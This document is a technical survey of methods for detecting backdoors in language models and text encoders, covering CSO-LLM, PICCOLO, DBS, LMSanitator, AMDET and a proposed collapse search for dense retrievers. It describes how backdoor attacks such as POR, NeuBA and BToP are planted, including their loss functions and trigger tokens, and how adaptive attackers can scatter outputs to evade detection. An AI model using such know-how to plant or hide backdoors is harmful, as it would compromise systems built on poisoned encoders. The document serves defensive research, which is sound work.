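A much larger follow-up, *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tested two sizes of Flan-T5 and two sizes of Qwen3 on film reviews and on questions sorted into seven topics. It used "Tell me seriously" again and added a rare token, "mb". It also changed the penalty, which now lowers a candidate's score if the candidate shifts the model's internal representation of a review in the direction from negative reviews to positive ones. In one backdoored model, the penalty moved "seriously" from 830th place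 to second.

The table totals the paper's recovery results over 240 backdoored models per trigger. For the three-word phrase, it counts each word separately, so a method that finds only "seriously" scores one out of three.

| Method | Words of "Tell me seriously" recovered | "mb" recovered |
|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, greedy search | 659 of 720 (92%) | 235 of 240 (98%) |
| The same search without the penalty | 112 of 720 (16%) | 158 of 240 (66%) |
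| UAT | 108 of 720 (15%) | 77 of 240 (32%) |
| PICCOLO | 40 of 720 (6%) | not tested |
| DBS | 28 of 720 (4%) | 18 of 240 (8%) |
| GBDA | 11 of 720 (2%) | 3 of 240 (1%) |

Li and colleagues could not test whether PICCOLO recovers "mb" because the word is missing from PICCOLO's word list. One of the paper's tables lists 0 out of 10 for this case, but according to the appendix, no test was run. Several rows for the larger Qwen3 model are also identical on the two datasets, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out one of the two sets hardly changes CSO-LLM's rates.

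PICCOLO still detected many of the "mb" backdoors without identifying the trigger. On film reviews with the smaller Qwen3 model, it flagged 39 of 40 backdoored models and none of the 10 clean ones. On the seven-topic task with the same model, it flagged only 10 of 40 backdoored models.

CSO-LLM's greedy search flagged 448 of 480 backdoored models (93%) and 5 of 80 clean ones (6%). If 1 checkpoint in 10 were backdoored, about 62% of its flags would be correct. The search takes 1,400 minutes for one of the smaller Qwen3 models. A second version, which uses soft triggers with the same penalty, takes 20 minutes. It flagged 86% of backdoored models and 12.5% of clean ones, but it cannot identify the trigger. Soft triggers can evidently help with detection if something keeps the search away from natural shortcuts.

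The other scanners' poor results should be read with some caution, because Li and colleagues adapted the scanners to models they were not designed for. DBS flagged 54 of the 80 clean models in these tests, but its accuracy was above 90% in Shen and colleagues' evaluation, where the defender could set the cutoff using models already known to be clean or backdoored. CSO-LLM's defender has no such models, so they make copies of the suspect model, plant a backdoor with the trigger "nb cf" in some of them, and tune the search until it finds that trigger.

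All these methods rely on a class label or a target response. DBS and PICCOLO try the possible labels one by one, and CSO-LLM also needs sample texts from each class to compute its penalty. A text encoder on its own provides no labels, target responses or sample texts. Replacing the label with another goal may also be difficult, since *LMSanitator* (2023) reports that PICCOLO barely converges on backdoors that were planted in a language encoder without targeting a particular task.

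### What makes a text trigger small

DECREE looks for a small pattern. The obvious equivalent for text is a short pattern, though how much a word changes the input depends on the input's length. One extra word adds 20% to a five-word query but only 0.5% to a 200-word document. Length also doesn't measure meaning, which matters more for some triggers than for others.

A rare token such as "mb" is the easiest trigger to find. It is short, so a scan of the vocabulary will reach it, and a clean model is unlikely to react to it strongly. "Tell me seriously" is harder to find because there are so many possible word combinations to search, but the phrase has little to do with whether a film is good, so a strong reaction to it is still suspicious.

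Ordinary words are harder to find as triggers when their meaning is related to the target class. When Li and colleagues planted "magnificent" as a trigger for "positive", CSO-LLM's greedy search caught all ten models. It caught none when the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", because its penalty rejects phrases like this. The attack also made other positive words, such as "excellent", turn negative reviews positive, with a median success rate of 42%, so a user might notice the problem by accident.

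A backdoor triggered by grammatical errors has no fixed string to recover. "She have a dog" and "they was late" could both activate it, though they share no words. The closest case that Liu and colleagues tested is Hidden Killer, an attack that rewrites sentences into a particular structure, such as one with an opening clause that begins "when you". PICCOLO detected it with at least 90% accuracy because the rewriting made phrases like "when you" far more common in the poisoned data. Varied grammatical errors might not make any phrase much more common. A search could still find a phrase that works as a trigger, such as "she have", because adding it to any text introduces a grammatical error. However, the defender might not realise that the backdoor responds to errors in general.

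If the trigger is a topic, a defender can find a phrase that activates the backdoor and still have little evidence that the encoder has one. Suppose the backdoor responds to any query about vaccines. Adding "vaccine side effects" to unrelated queries would activate it and bring their embeddings closer together. But a clean encoder should also bring them closer together, because all the queries now mention vaccines. To tell the two apart, the defender would have to know how much closer the embeddings would get in a clean encoder.

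## LMSanitator: recovering the output vector of a backdoored language encoder

The 2023 paper *LMSanitator*, by Wei, Meng and colleagues, introduced a defense against attacks that make a pretrained encoder produce one fixed output, the target vector, whenever a trigger appears in the text. The method searches for this abnormal output, whereas PICCOLO, DBS and CSO-LLM search for words that make a model give the attacker's answer. A defender who recovers the target vector can flag the encoder without labels or knowledge of the trigger.

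### Backdoors tied to a vector

BERT and similar encoders produce one output vector per token. Text classifiers built on these encoders usually use the vector of the classification token, a special token that BERT puts at the start of every text. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) introduced POR, an attack that replaces this vector with a target vector $v$ when the text contains the trigger.

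The attacker makes two copies of a clean encoder, trains one and freezes the other as a reference. Let $T_i$ be the trained copy's output for token $i$, with $i=0$ for the classification token, and let $T'_i$ be the reference's output. MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between two vectors' entries. The attacker minimises

$$\sum_{i\ge 0}\mathrm{MSE}(T_i,T'_i)\ \text{ on clean texts,}\qquad \mathrm{MSE}(T_0,v)+\sum_{i\ge 1}\mathrm{MSE}(T_i,T'_i)\ \text{ on triggered texts}$$

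The first loss keeps the encoder's behavior normal on clean texts. The second changes only the classification token's output. Any classifier a victim later builds on the encoder receives nearly the same vector for every triggered text, so it gives them all the same label.

As with BadEncoder, the label depends on the victim's classifier. Shen and colleagues therefore plant several triggers with different target vectors, hoping that at least one leads to the label they want. For tasks that label every word, such as finding the names of people and places, a variant called POR-NER maps every token's output to the target vector.

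Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, developed a similar attack, NeuBA, which adds the backdoor loss to the encoder's ordinary pretraining. They chose rare tokens as triggers so that a victim's training data would seldom contain them and fine-tuning would not erase the backdoor. On BERT, the attack success rate was 92% to 100% for sentiment, toxicity and spam classification. These figures are the best of five fine-tuning runs for each label, and the label a trigger produced could change between runs.

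A third attack, BToP, targets the mask token, which stands for a missing word. Some classifiers put a phrase such as "It was ___" before a film review and use the encoder's output for the mask token to fill the gap. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) reports an attack success rate of nearly 100% on all six datasets tested.

LMSanitator is mainly meant for victims who use prompt tuning, which freezes the encoder and trains a small number of extra vectors for each task. Prompt tuning leaves these backdoors intact, whereas fine-tuning the whole encoder on a large dataset gradually weakens them. The attacks also take little compute; Wei and colleagues backdoored RoBERTa-base, an encoder similar to BERT, in less than 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

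### Searching for the output

Wei and colleagues based their search on two effects of a trigger, displacement and collapse. They saw displacement when they inserted triggers and 200 ordinary words into a sentence, one at a time. The triggers moved the encoder's output much further than the ordinary words did. They saw collapse when they inserted one trigger into 200 different sentences. The outputs, which had been scattered, gathered at nearly one point.

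The search still has to change the input to produce these effects, and it does so with a soft trigger. It never has to convert that trigger into words, so it avoids the loss that conversion would cause.

1. The defender collects clean texts, 2,000 in the main experiments, and makes two frozen copies of the suspect encoder.
2. They insert a soft trigger of seven vectors at a random position in each text and run the result through one copy. The other copy processes the text unchanged.
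3. They compute a loss that rewards displacement and collapse, and adjust the soft trigger to lower it.
4. After a few passes over the texts, they check whether the displacement is large enough. If so, they save the output vector and the soft trigger as a candidate.
5. They start again with the embeddings of seven other vocabulary entries. They use 30 starts to judge an encoder, or 1,000 to look for all its target vectors.

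The random position suits attacks such as POR, whose triggers work anywhere in the text. The second copy only provides the suspect encoder's output for each text without the soft trigger. It contains any backdoor that the first copy contains, so it is not a clean reference encoder.

Write $F(x)$ for the output under examination, such as the classification token's, and $x'$ for a text with the soft trigger. For a batch of $N$ texts, the displacement loss is

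$$\mathcal{L}_D=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\mathrm{MSE}\big(F(x'_p),F(x_p)\big)$$

The search saves a candidate only if the average MSE exceeds a threshold of 0.1 to 0.5, depending on the encoder. A target vector whose entries are all 1 or −1, like those in the experiments, would give an MSE of about 1 if the normal outputs were close to zero.

Wei and colleagues measure collapse with Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a total is spread. They compute it for each entry of the output vector, using that entry's values across the batch. The entropy is highest when all the texts have the same value, so the search maximises it. With 32 texts, the maximum is $\ln 32\approx 3.466$, and the usual threshold for accepting a candidate is 3.446.

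That threshold is stricter than it may look. The paper doesn't spell out how it turns the values into shares of a total, but the threshold fits a softmax, the function that also appears in DBS. In that case, when an entry's values have a small standard deviation $\sigma$ across the batch, the entropy is about

$$\ln N-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

and the threshold corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.2. The 32 outputs therefore have to agree closely in a typical entry, compared with the gap of 2 between the possible entries of the target vector.

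### Avoiding vectors already found

A third loss term steers later searches away from vectors that earlier ones found. In the paper it is

$$\mathcal{L}_P=-\max_i\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(F(x'),c_i\big)$$

where the $c_i$ are the saved vectors. This works when there is one saved vector, because the loss falls as the output moves away from it. With more than one, the maximum selects the saved vector that is furthest away, although the nearest one is the one to avoid.

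Suppose the search has saved two vectors with entries of 1 and −1 that differ in half their entries, so the MSE between them is 2. If the search returns to the first vector, the loss is −2, because the MSE to the second is 2. If it finds a third vector that differs from both in half its entries, the loss is also −2, so the formula gives the new vector no advantage. Using the minimum distance instead would give a loss of 0 for the old vector and −2 for the new one.

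The released code may differ from the formula, because the term helped in practice. On BERT-base, LMSanitator needed 53 starts to find three different vectors with the term, but found only two after 1,000 starts without it.

### Why the search needs many starts

For most soft triggers, a small adjustment hardly changes the loss, so the search has little guidance. On RoBERTa-large with one target vector, a basic search converged in only about 1 run in 20. Wei and colleagues added the restarts and a variable learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. The rate starts high to cross the regions where the loss is nearly flat, then drops to 1% of its initial value once the gradient becomes steep. Without the variable rate, the search rarely converged on RoBERTa-base, but BERT-base was unaffected.

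If each run has a 1 in 20 chance of success, the chance that 30 independent runs all fail is

$$0.95^{30}\approx 0.21$$

Restarts alone should therefore detect about 79% of such models. In a later test, the complete method detected 77% of RoBERTa-large models with a single one-word trigger and 80% of those with a single phrase. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that restarts accounted for most of the detections on this encoder.

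### Two filters against false alarms

LMSanitator starts its search 30 times and needs only one success, so it has many chances to find something odd in a clean encoder. It therefore filters the candidates and flags the encoder only if at least one remains.

The first filter rejects a soft trigger if any of its numbers lies outside the range of values in the encoder's embedding table. A real trigger consists of tokens from that table, so its embeddings are always within the range. A clean encoder may respond strangely to a soft trigger outside the range, but an attacker couldn't exploit this because no text can produce that input.

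This filter is loose because a vector can be within the range and still be far from every real word. Any mixture of word embeddings passes, since an average always lies between the smallest and largest values. The DBS paper found that such mixtures could drive the loss close to zero on a clean classifier.

The second filter rejects soft triggers that move the outputs a long way without bringing them together. The search minimises a sum of losses, so a very large displacement can give a low total even if the outputs remain scattered. Wei and colleagues observed this in clean models as well. A soft trigger can disrupt every text in a different way, whereas a backdoor of this type maps all texts to the same output vector. Requiring high entropy removes the triggers that only disrupt the texts.

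Checking displacement guards against mistaking outputs that were already similar for an effect of the trigger. If an encoder's normal outputs were already very similar, a soft trigger with no effect would pass the collapse test, as an empty mask could in DECREE, but it would not move the outputs.

LMSanitator always uses a soft trigger of seven vectors, enough for about three words. Unlike DECREE, it doesn't measure trigger size to decide whether an encoder is backdoored. It assumes that seven vectors within the normal range will not both shift a clean encoder's outputs and make them nearly identical, but this assumption sometimes fails.

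### Detection results

Wei and colleagues scanned 480 backdoored and 480 clean models. Each backdoored model had six triggers, chosen at random from a list of 200 words and two-word phrases.

| Encoder | POR | NeuBA | BToP | POR-NER | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 28 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 8 of 120 |
| RoBERTa-base | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 13 of 120 |
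| BERT-large | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 8 of 120 |
| BERT-base | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 0 of 120 |

LMSanitator detected 440 of 480 backdoored models (91.7%) and flagged 29 of 480 clean ones (6.0%), for an overall accuracy of 92.8%. At these rates, about 63% of flags would be correct if 1 checkpoint in 10 were backdoored, but only about 1.5% if 1 in 1,000 were.

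Most of the misses were on RoBERTa-large, where the search often failed to converge. Wei and colleagues recommend more restarts on large encoders and fewer on small ones. More restarts would also produce more false alarms. Scans of the classification token flagged 9 of 60 clean RoBERTa-base models (15%) after 30 starts. If every start had the same independent chance of a false alarm, 100 starts would flag about 42% of clean models.

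The false-alarm rate is less certain than 480 tests would suggest, because all the clean models were fine-tuned from just four pretrained encoders. The rate ranged from zero on BERT-base to 11% on RoBERTa-base, and a different encoder could fall outside this range. Wei and colleagues also set the thresholds separately for each encoder, using five models they had backdoored with BToP, so a defender with a new type of encoder would have to do the same. As in DECREE's evaluation, they kept only models in which the attack had worked.

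The scan also examined the output that the attacker had targeted, but a defender may not know which output that is. Someone who plans to use only the classification token can scan that output alone, because a backdoor elsewhere would not affect their classifier. A site that checks encoders for every possible use would need three scans, for the classification token, the mask token and the ordinary tokens. On RoBERTa-base, the false-alarm rates of these scans were 15%, 10% and 3%, respectively. If the false alarms were independent, about 26% of clean models would fail at least one scan.

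Scanning a BERT-base model took about 7 minutes on one graphics card, and most large encoders took about 16 minutes.

### The comparison with PICCOLO

To compare the two scanners, Wei and colleagues used POR to plant six triggers in each of 12 encoders and ran 20 searches per encoder with each scanner. PICCOLO needs labels, so they trained a news classifier on each encoder and ran PICCOLO five times for each of the classifier's four topics. Over its 240 searches, PICCOLO converged 8 times and found none of the triggers. LMSanitator converged 93 times in the same number of searches and found 33 of the 72 target vectors, including at least one in every encoder.

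The comparison is a little unfair to PICCOLO, because Wei and colleagues switched off its sensitivity test. That test assumes the backdoor is in the classifier, whereas POR puts it in the encoder. Still, PICCOLO converged in only 8 of 240 searches, which suggests that searching for words through a label is a poor way to find this type of backdoor.

### Finding every vector

A defender who wants to keep using a flagged encoder needs all its target vectors, because each trigger has its own. In a separate test on 42 backdoored models, running 1,000 starts per model recovered 239 of the 252 planted vectors (94.8%) and took between 3 and 24 hours per model. Stopping after 200 starts without a new vector would have recovered 228.

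The search also returned vectors that the attacker had not planted. At least some came from combinations of triggers. For example, inserting both "qt" and "pt" produced an output that resembled one of the extra vectors. The verdict is still correct, since the encoder that produces these vectors is backdoored anyway, but the number of recovered vectors is not a reliable count of the triggers.

Wei and colleagues also searched two backdoored models that the NeuBA researchers published on Hugging Face. They found all six vectors in the RoBERTa model, whose triggers include "Kinnikuman" and "practition", and five of six in the BERT model, whose triggers are mathematical symbols. The test is useful because someone else made the models, but it used 1,000 starts on models already known to be backdoored, so it doesn't show how often a normal 30-start scan would flag such models.

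The defender can use the recovered vectors to detect triggers while the encoder is in use. LMSanitator compares the signs of each output's entries with those of the recovered vectors. If at least 80% match, it treats the text as containing a trigger and removes a few words at a time until the match disappears. Across 72 combinations of task, attack and encoder, this brought the attack success rate below 5% in 50 cases and below 1% in 40. These are best-case results, because Wei and colleagues added any planted vectors that the search had missed to the recovered set.

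### Attackers who know the method

An attacker could try to defeat either half of the search by training triggered outputs to scatter rather than collapse, or by keeping them statistically close to clean outputs to avoid displacement. Wei and colleagues tested both changes on RoBERTa-base with POR, using 30 backdoored models per setting and a classifier for four news topics.

| Attacker's change | Weight | Texts given any wrong label | Texts given the trigger's own label | Models detected |
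|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter the outputs | 5 | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| | 6 | 78% | 38% | 50% |
| | 7 | 41% | 18% | 3% |
| Stay close to clean outputs | 0.2 | 98% | 91% | 97% |
| | 0.3 | 83% | 54% | 87% |
| | 0.4 | 40% | 28% | 60% |

Both changes reduce detection, but they weaken the attack by a similar amount. The most worrying case is scattering with a weight of 6, where half the models escape detection and a trigger can still cause an error in 78% of texts, but the attacker has little control over which error. Such an attack could sabotage a classifier but would not reliably get spam past a filter.

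DRUPE lost much less effectiveness by evading DECREE, because its attacker knew the target class and could scatter triggered images inside that class's region. The attackers here don't know what classifier the victim will build, so scattered outputs can end up on different sides of its boundaries. An attacker with a particular task in mind might do better, but Wei and colleagues did not test this.

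Planting only one trigger also makes the search harder because there is only one target vector to find. Detection fell to about 78% on RoBERTa-large but stayed at 97% or higher on the other three encoders. However, an attacker who plants only one trigger has only one chance of reaching the label they want.

Another limitation is that the main tests planted only artificial target vectors, with long blocks of 1s and −1s that ordinary text is unlikely to produce. An attacker could instead choose the embedding of a real sentence as the target. It would probably lie closer to the embeddings of other texts, so the trigger would shift the encoder's output less.

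### Text encoders inside image-text models

The LMSanitator results date from 2023 and cover encoders of BERT's generation, the largest of which takes up 1.6 GB on disk. Output vectors had 768 or 1,024 entries in the main tests, but some text encoders now produce vectors with 4,096. Detection was weaker on RoBERTa-large, so it may be weaker still on encoders with these longer outputs. No independent retest on larger encoders appears to have been published.

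*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the closest successor, AMDET, which is designed for the text encoders of CLIP and two related models, SigLIP and LongCLIP. Text-to-image generators use such encoders to interpret prompts, so a backdoored encoder can make a generator draw a cat whatever else the prompt asks for. The backdoor targets here are the embeddings of real texts or images.

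AMDET also trains a soft trigger, a single vector inserted at the start of each text, and rewards displacement. However, it rewards similarity between the output vectors of the tokens within each text, and doesn't require different texts to have the same output vector. Wang and colleagues noticed that a trigger makes the output vectors of all the tokens within a text similar to each other, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8. They trace this to the encoder's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others. In a backdoored encoder, the tokens draw mostly on the trigger, so their outputs all reflect it.

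A third term compares the suspect encoder with a clean reference encoder, such as the official CLIP, and favors soft triggers that make their outputs differ. LMSanitator has no equivalent term because its second encoder is a copy of the suspect one.

Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's official CLIP also fails this kind of test, although nobody is known to have planted a backdoor in it. The search produced a soft trigger that moved the embeddings and made the tokens alike. When they added this trigger to different prompts, an image generator drew almost the same picture each time. They compare this to adversarial perturbations. It is a serious problem for any search among soft triggers, because displacement and collapse can occur together in a clean encoder.

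AMDET examines the loss around the recovered soft trigger. In backdoored encoders, the loss rises smoothly in every direction, like the sides of a bowl, while in clean ones it varies irregularly. AMDET evaluates the loss on a grid of nearby points and measures its curvature at each. It flags the encoder only if at least 80% of the curvature values are positive and the conditions on displacement and similarity are also met.

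The evaluation used 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean encoders. The false-alarm rates below follow from the reported precision, assuming the clean encoders were split equally among the model types.

| Text encoder | Backdoored encoders flagged | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91% | about 13% |
| LongCLIP | 96% | about 13% |
| SigLIP | 79% | 0% |

Across all three, AMDET detected 89% of backdoored encoders and flagged about 9% of clean ones. Both rates are slightly worse than LMSanitator's, but the two evaluations used different encoders and attacks, and Wang and colleagues do not compare the methods directly. AMDET's detection rate on CLIP stayed above 90% for triggers of 1 to 15 tokens, an advantage of not having to recover the trigger's words.

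False alarms on CLIP may be more common than the table suggests. In the experiments that vary one setting at a time, the standard version of AMDET detected 97% of backdoored CLIP encoders, but with a precision of only 76%. If half the encoders in those tests were clean, it wrongly flagged about 31% of the clean ones. Removing the displacement term raised this rate to about 79%, so the term seems important for preventing false alarms.

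Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who train the encoder to keep the tokens in triggered texts dissimilar. At the strongest setting, AMDET still detected 97% of the backdoored encoders, but the attack success rate was 97.5%. The attackers could have made this training much stronger before losing their backdoor, so the test doesn't show where detection would fail.

AMDET also depends heavily on the clean reference encoder. When Wang and colleagues removed the comparison with it, the search detected no backdoored encoders. A defender can use the official CLIP to check a modified version of CLIP, but may have no trusted, related encoder to compare with one that an unknown developer trained from scratch.

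## Adapting the search to sentence embedders and dense retrievers

Sentence embedders turn a whole query or passage into one vector. Like image encoders, they and the dense retrievers that use them come without labels. One way to adapt DECREE is therefore to keep its goal of collapse and replace the image patch with a short string of tokens. The search described here is a proposal, not a published method. Two searches of arXiv found no paper on scanning a text embedder for collapse, although one may exist elsewhere.

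### A collapse search over tokens

Take $N$ unrelated queries $q_1,\dots,q_N$ and add the same string $t$ of $k$ tokens to each, written $q_i\oplus t$. With $E$ for the embedder, the average similarity between different queries is

$$s(t)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos\big(E(q_i\oplus t),E(q_j\oplus t)\big)$$

This average leaves out each query's similarity to itself, which DECREE's average includes. The baseline, $s_0$, is the same average without any added tokens. The defender wants the smallest $k$ for which some string raises $s(t)$ to a chosen level.

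1. They collect queries on unrelated subjects, say 128 of them, and put them in the format the embedder expects.
2. They embed the queries unchanged and compute $s_0$.
3. For $k=1$, they add each token in the vocabulary to all the queries, always in the same position, and keep the token with the highest $s(t)$. For longer strings they need a greedy or gradient-guided search, as with text classifiers.
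4. They test the best string on fresh queries, in case it only suits the first 128.
5. They increase $k$ until a string passes on the fresh queries too. Its length, $k^*$, is the trigger size.
6. They repeat the whole search on clean checkpoints of the same kind and see whether the suspect's $k^*$ is unusually small.

There are 8,128 pairs among 128 queries, but the defender doesn't have to compare them one by one. If $m$ is the average of the embeddings after scaling each to length 1, then

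$$s=\frac{N\|m\|^2-1}{N-1}$$

so one average per candidate string is enough.

For $k=1$ the search tries every candidate, so its result is exact for those queries and that position. For longer strings it can miss the best candidate, so $k^*$ is only an upper bound on the true minimum. $k^*$ is also a coarse measure because it is a whole number. Two encoders could both need two tokens, even though a single token produces most of the effect in one and almost none in the other. It therefore makes sense to keep the best $s(t)$ at every length as well as $k^*$.

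### Why 0.99 is the wrong threshold

DECREE's threshold of 0.99 suits encoders on which unrelated images have a cosine similarity of about 0.22. Some text embedders give unrelated texts much higher scores. According to the Hugging Face documentation page for *E5-large*, one of the widely used E5 embedders, its cosine similarities normally lie between about 0.7 and 1.0, so two unrelated texts can score 0.7 or more. In the discussion thread *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH*, a user reports a score of 0.79 for unrelated sentences on another embedder, GTE-large.

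The documentation attributes E5's narrow range to a low temperature $\tau$ in the contrastive loss. E5's developer used 0.01 and notes in *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, another discussion thread, that the common sentence-transformers software uses 0.05 by default. The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the model has to give the right passage 99% of the probability against 1,000 wrong ones that are all equally similar to the query. The right passage must then lead by

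$$\tau\ln(99{,}000)\approx 11.5\,\tau$$

which is 0.58 at a temperature of 0.05 but only 0.12 at 0.01. At the lower temperature, the model can satisfy the loss while all its embeddings point in roughly the same direction. This does no harm in search, where only the order of the scores matters, but it makes a fixed threshold for collapse hard to interpret.

A better measure is how much of the remaining distance to 1 the added tokens cover:

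$$R=\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}$$

$R$ is 0 if the tokens change nothing on average and 1 if they make all the embeddings point in the same direction. For embeddings of length 1, $1-s$ equals their variance around their average, so $R$ is the share of the original variance that the tokens remove.

Consider two encoders with baselines of 0.22 and 0.75.

| Average similarity with the tokens | $R$ at baseline 0.22 | $R$ at baseline 0.75 |
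|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.987 | 0.960 |

An average of 0.75 is a large change for the first encoder but no change for the second. DECREE's threshold is more lenient on the second encoder, where it allows 4% of the original spread to remain, compared with 1.3% on the first. The defender would have to raise the threshold to about 0.997 on the second encoder to make it equally strict.

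On this scale, the white square in Feng and colleagues' first comparison scores 0.99 on the backdoored image encoder and 0.09 on the clean one. Carlini and Terzis's poisoned model scores only about 0.76, although its backdoor worked about half the time. The examples below use a threshold of 0.95, which would miss a text backdoor of that strength. The geometry doesn't determine the right threshold, so the defender has to set it using clean embedders.

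The baseline must also include any text the application adds to every query. E5 expects each query to begin with "query: ", and according to its documentation, results get worse without the prefix. If the prefix is included in the test but not in the baseline, its effect will be counted as part of the trigger's effect.

### Trigger size in tokens

The textual counterpart of DECREE's trigger size is the share of the query that the added tokens make up. For $k$ tokens added to a query of $n$ tokens, it is

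$$\frac{k}{n+k}$$

One token added to a 12-token query makes up 1/13 (7.7%) of the result, and two make up 2/14 (14.3%). With DECREE's 10% cutoff, the defender could therefore flag only one-token triggers on such queries.

On shorter queries, the cutoff would flag nothing. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) reports that queries average 5.96 words in MS MARCO and 193 words in ArguAna, where each query is a whole argument. If each word counts as one token, a single token added to an average MS MARCO query makes up 14% of the resulting text. On an average ArguAna query, the same cutoff would allow 21 added tokens. An optimiser can influence a clean encoder in many ways with 21 freely chosen tokens.

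The token count determines how many strings the search can choose from, and so how likely it is to find a strong one by chance. The token share indicates how much the text has changed, and so how much a clean encoder's output should change. A useful comparison between a suspect and a clean checkpoint uses the same queries at every $k$, so that both count and share match.

### Shared text and pooling

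Any embedder will collapse if the shared text is long enough, just as any image encoder will if the pattern covers the whole image. How quickly this happens depends partly on pooling, the step that turns the tokens' output vectors into one embedding. E5 averages the vectors (mean pooling), while other embedders keep only the output of the classification token at the start (first-token pooling).

Mean pooling allows a rough calculation. Assume for the moment that the shared tokens don't affect the outputs of the query's own tokens, or the reverse. If the $n$ outputs from query $i$ average to $a_i$ and the $k$ shared outputs average to $b$, the embedding is

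$$\frac{n\,a_i+k\,b}{n+k}$$

Assume also that $b$ and all the $a_i$ have the same length, and that the shared text is about as similar to each query as the queries are to each other. Then

$$R=1-\frac{n^2}{n^2+2nk\,s_0+k^2}$$

The table gives the average similarity for 12-token queries on clean encoders with the two baselines, with $R$ in brackets.

| Shared tokens | Baseline 0.22 | Baseline 0.75 |
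|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 (0.04) | 0.78 (0.12) |
| 12 | 0.68 (0.59) | 0.93 (0.71) |
| 50 | 0.96 (0.95) | 0.99 (0.96) |
| 100 | 0.989 (0.987) | 0.997 (0.988) |

The shared text could be an email footer, with no backdoor involved. With the fixed threshold of 0.99, the encoder with the higher baseline collapses after 51 shared tokens and the other after 103. If the defender instead requires $R$ to reach 0.95, they collapse after 45 and 50 tokens, respectively. The relative measure thus removes most of the difference caused by the baseline alone.

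Real encoders are more complicated because attention lets each token influence the others' outputs. If a one-token trigger changed only its own output vector, and that vector had ordinary length, it would contribute about one part in 13 to a mean-pooled embedding. To collapse the embedding strongly, the backdoor has to give the trigger an unusually long output vector or use attention to change the other tokens' outputs.

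First-token pooling has no averaging step to dilute the trigger. The classification token can attend heavily to one token and ignore the rest, so a single trigger can determine the whole embedding. A long footer, however, may have little effect if the encoder has learned to disregard it. The defender has to measure these effects because no formula based on length will predict them.

A scan also has to use the same pooling as the application. The POR attack, for example, replaces only the classification token's output. With first-token pooling, the embeddings of triggered inputs collapse almost completely. With mean pooling, they may barely change unless the target vector is much longer than the normal outputs, because a 12-token query with one trigger token and BERT's two special tokens has 15 outputs, and the attack replaces only one. The attack would then do little damage, so passing the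 encoder would be correct for an application that uses mean pooling but wrong for one that uses first-token pooling.

### Which attacks cause collapse

Whether a collapse search can find a retriever backdoor depends on where the backdoor sends triggered queries. Xu and colleagues built three attacks with a fixed trigger, such as the word "author". The first sends every triggered query to one chosen document. The second sends each query to a passage with low relevance to that query. The third promotes passages that make an AI search agent keep searching. Xu and colleagues also describe earlier attacks triggered by grammatical errors, a topic, or particular queries the attacker selected in advance.

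| Attack | Expected signal in the query embeddings | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed token sends all queries to one document | Collapse, usually with displacement | Collapse search over tokens |
| A fixed token sends each query to a different irrelevant passage | Displacement without collapse | Displacement search, compared with a clean reference encoder |
| A fixed token favours passages that prolong the search | Displacement, with collapse only if the same passages recur | Displacement search, compared with a clean reference encoder |
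| A topic sends queries to one document | Queries on the topic move closer together than they should | No fixed string to find; compare the topic's queries on a clean reference encoder |
| Grammatical errors favour passages that the attacker planted | Queries with errors move away from their corrected versions | No fixed string to find; compare both versions of the same queries |
| Selected queries retrieve the attacker's passage | Only those queries move | None, unless the defender guesses the queries |

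Even in the first row, collapse is only a prediction. Xu and colleagues train the target document to outscore its competitors, which doesn't require the triggered queries to become nearly identical. If every triggered query has a cosine similarity of $r$ to the target document, their average similarity to each other is at least about $r^2$. Suppose the best competing document scores 0.84 and the target scores 0.85. The target ranks first, but the guaranteed average is only 0.72, less than the baseline of 0.75 in the example above. A targeted backdoor could therefore work on an embedder like E5 without any measurable collapse. Training may well push the similarity much higher than necessary, as it did for images, but this needs to be checked.

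The second row also has exceptions. The attacker chooses the passages that score lowest for each query, but a few odd passages might score lowest for many queries. The triggered queries would then gather around those passages and partly collapse.

An attack that scatters its queries calls for a displacement search. The scale depends on the baseline here too, so a sensible measure is

$$\frac{1-\cos\big(E(q),E(q\oplus t)\big)}{1-s_0}$$

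which equals 1 when the token moves a query as far as the typical distance to an unrelated one. LMSanitator's second filter, which requires the outputs to come together, would reject a trigger of this kind.

One search that Xu and colleagues test optimizes for displacement alone. They insert one soft token and adjust it to maximize the distance it moves the suspect encoder's query embeddings, minus half the distance it moves those of a clean reference encoder. The subtraction is important because many ordinary words should move an embedding, as when adding "not" or "1987" to a question changes its meaning. Xu and colleagues use the recovered vector to detect individual queries that contain a trigger, not to decide whether the checkpoint is backdoored.

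A token can also change the search results without moving the embedding much. *RAGLeak* (2026) measures the effect of adding one emoji to queries from three datasets. The emoji is meant to trigger a backdoor in the language model that reads the results, without affecting the retriever. The average similarity between the original and modified query embeddings stayed above 0.998, but the top three documents changed for 14% to 20% of queries, usually by one document. Changed results are therefore weak evidence of a backdoor in the retriever unless the change is large or always promotes the same documents.

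### Query encoders and document encoders

So far the search has covered only the query encoder. The document encoder may be a separate network or, as in E5, the same network with a different prefix. If the networks are separate, a scan of one cannot reveal a backdoor in the other.

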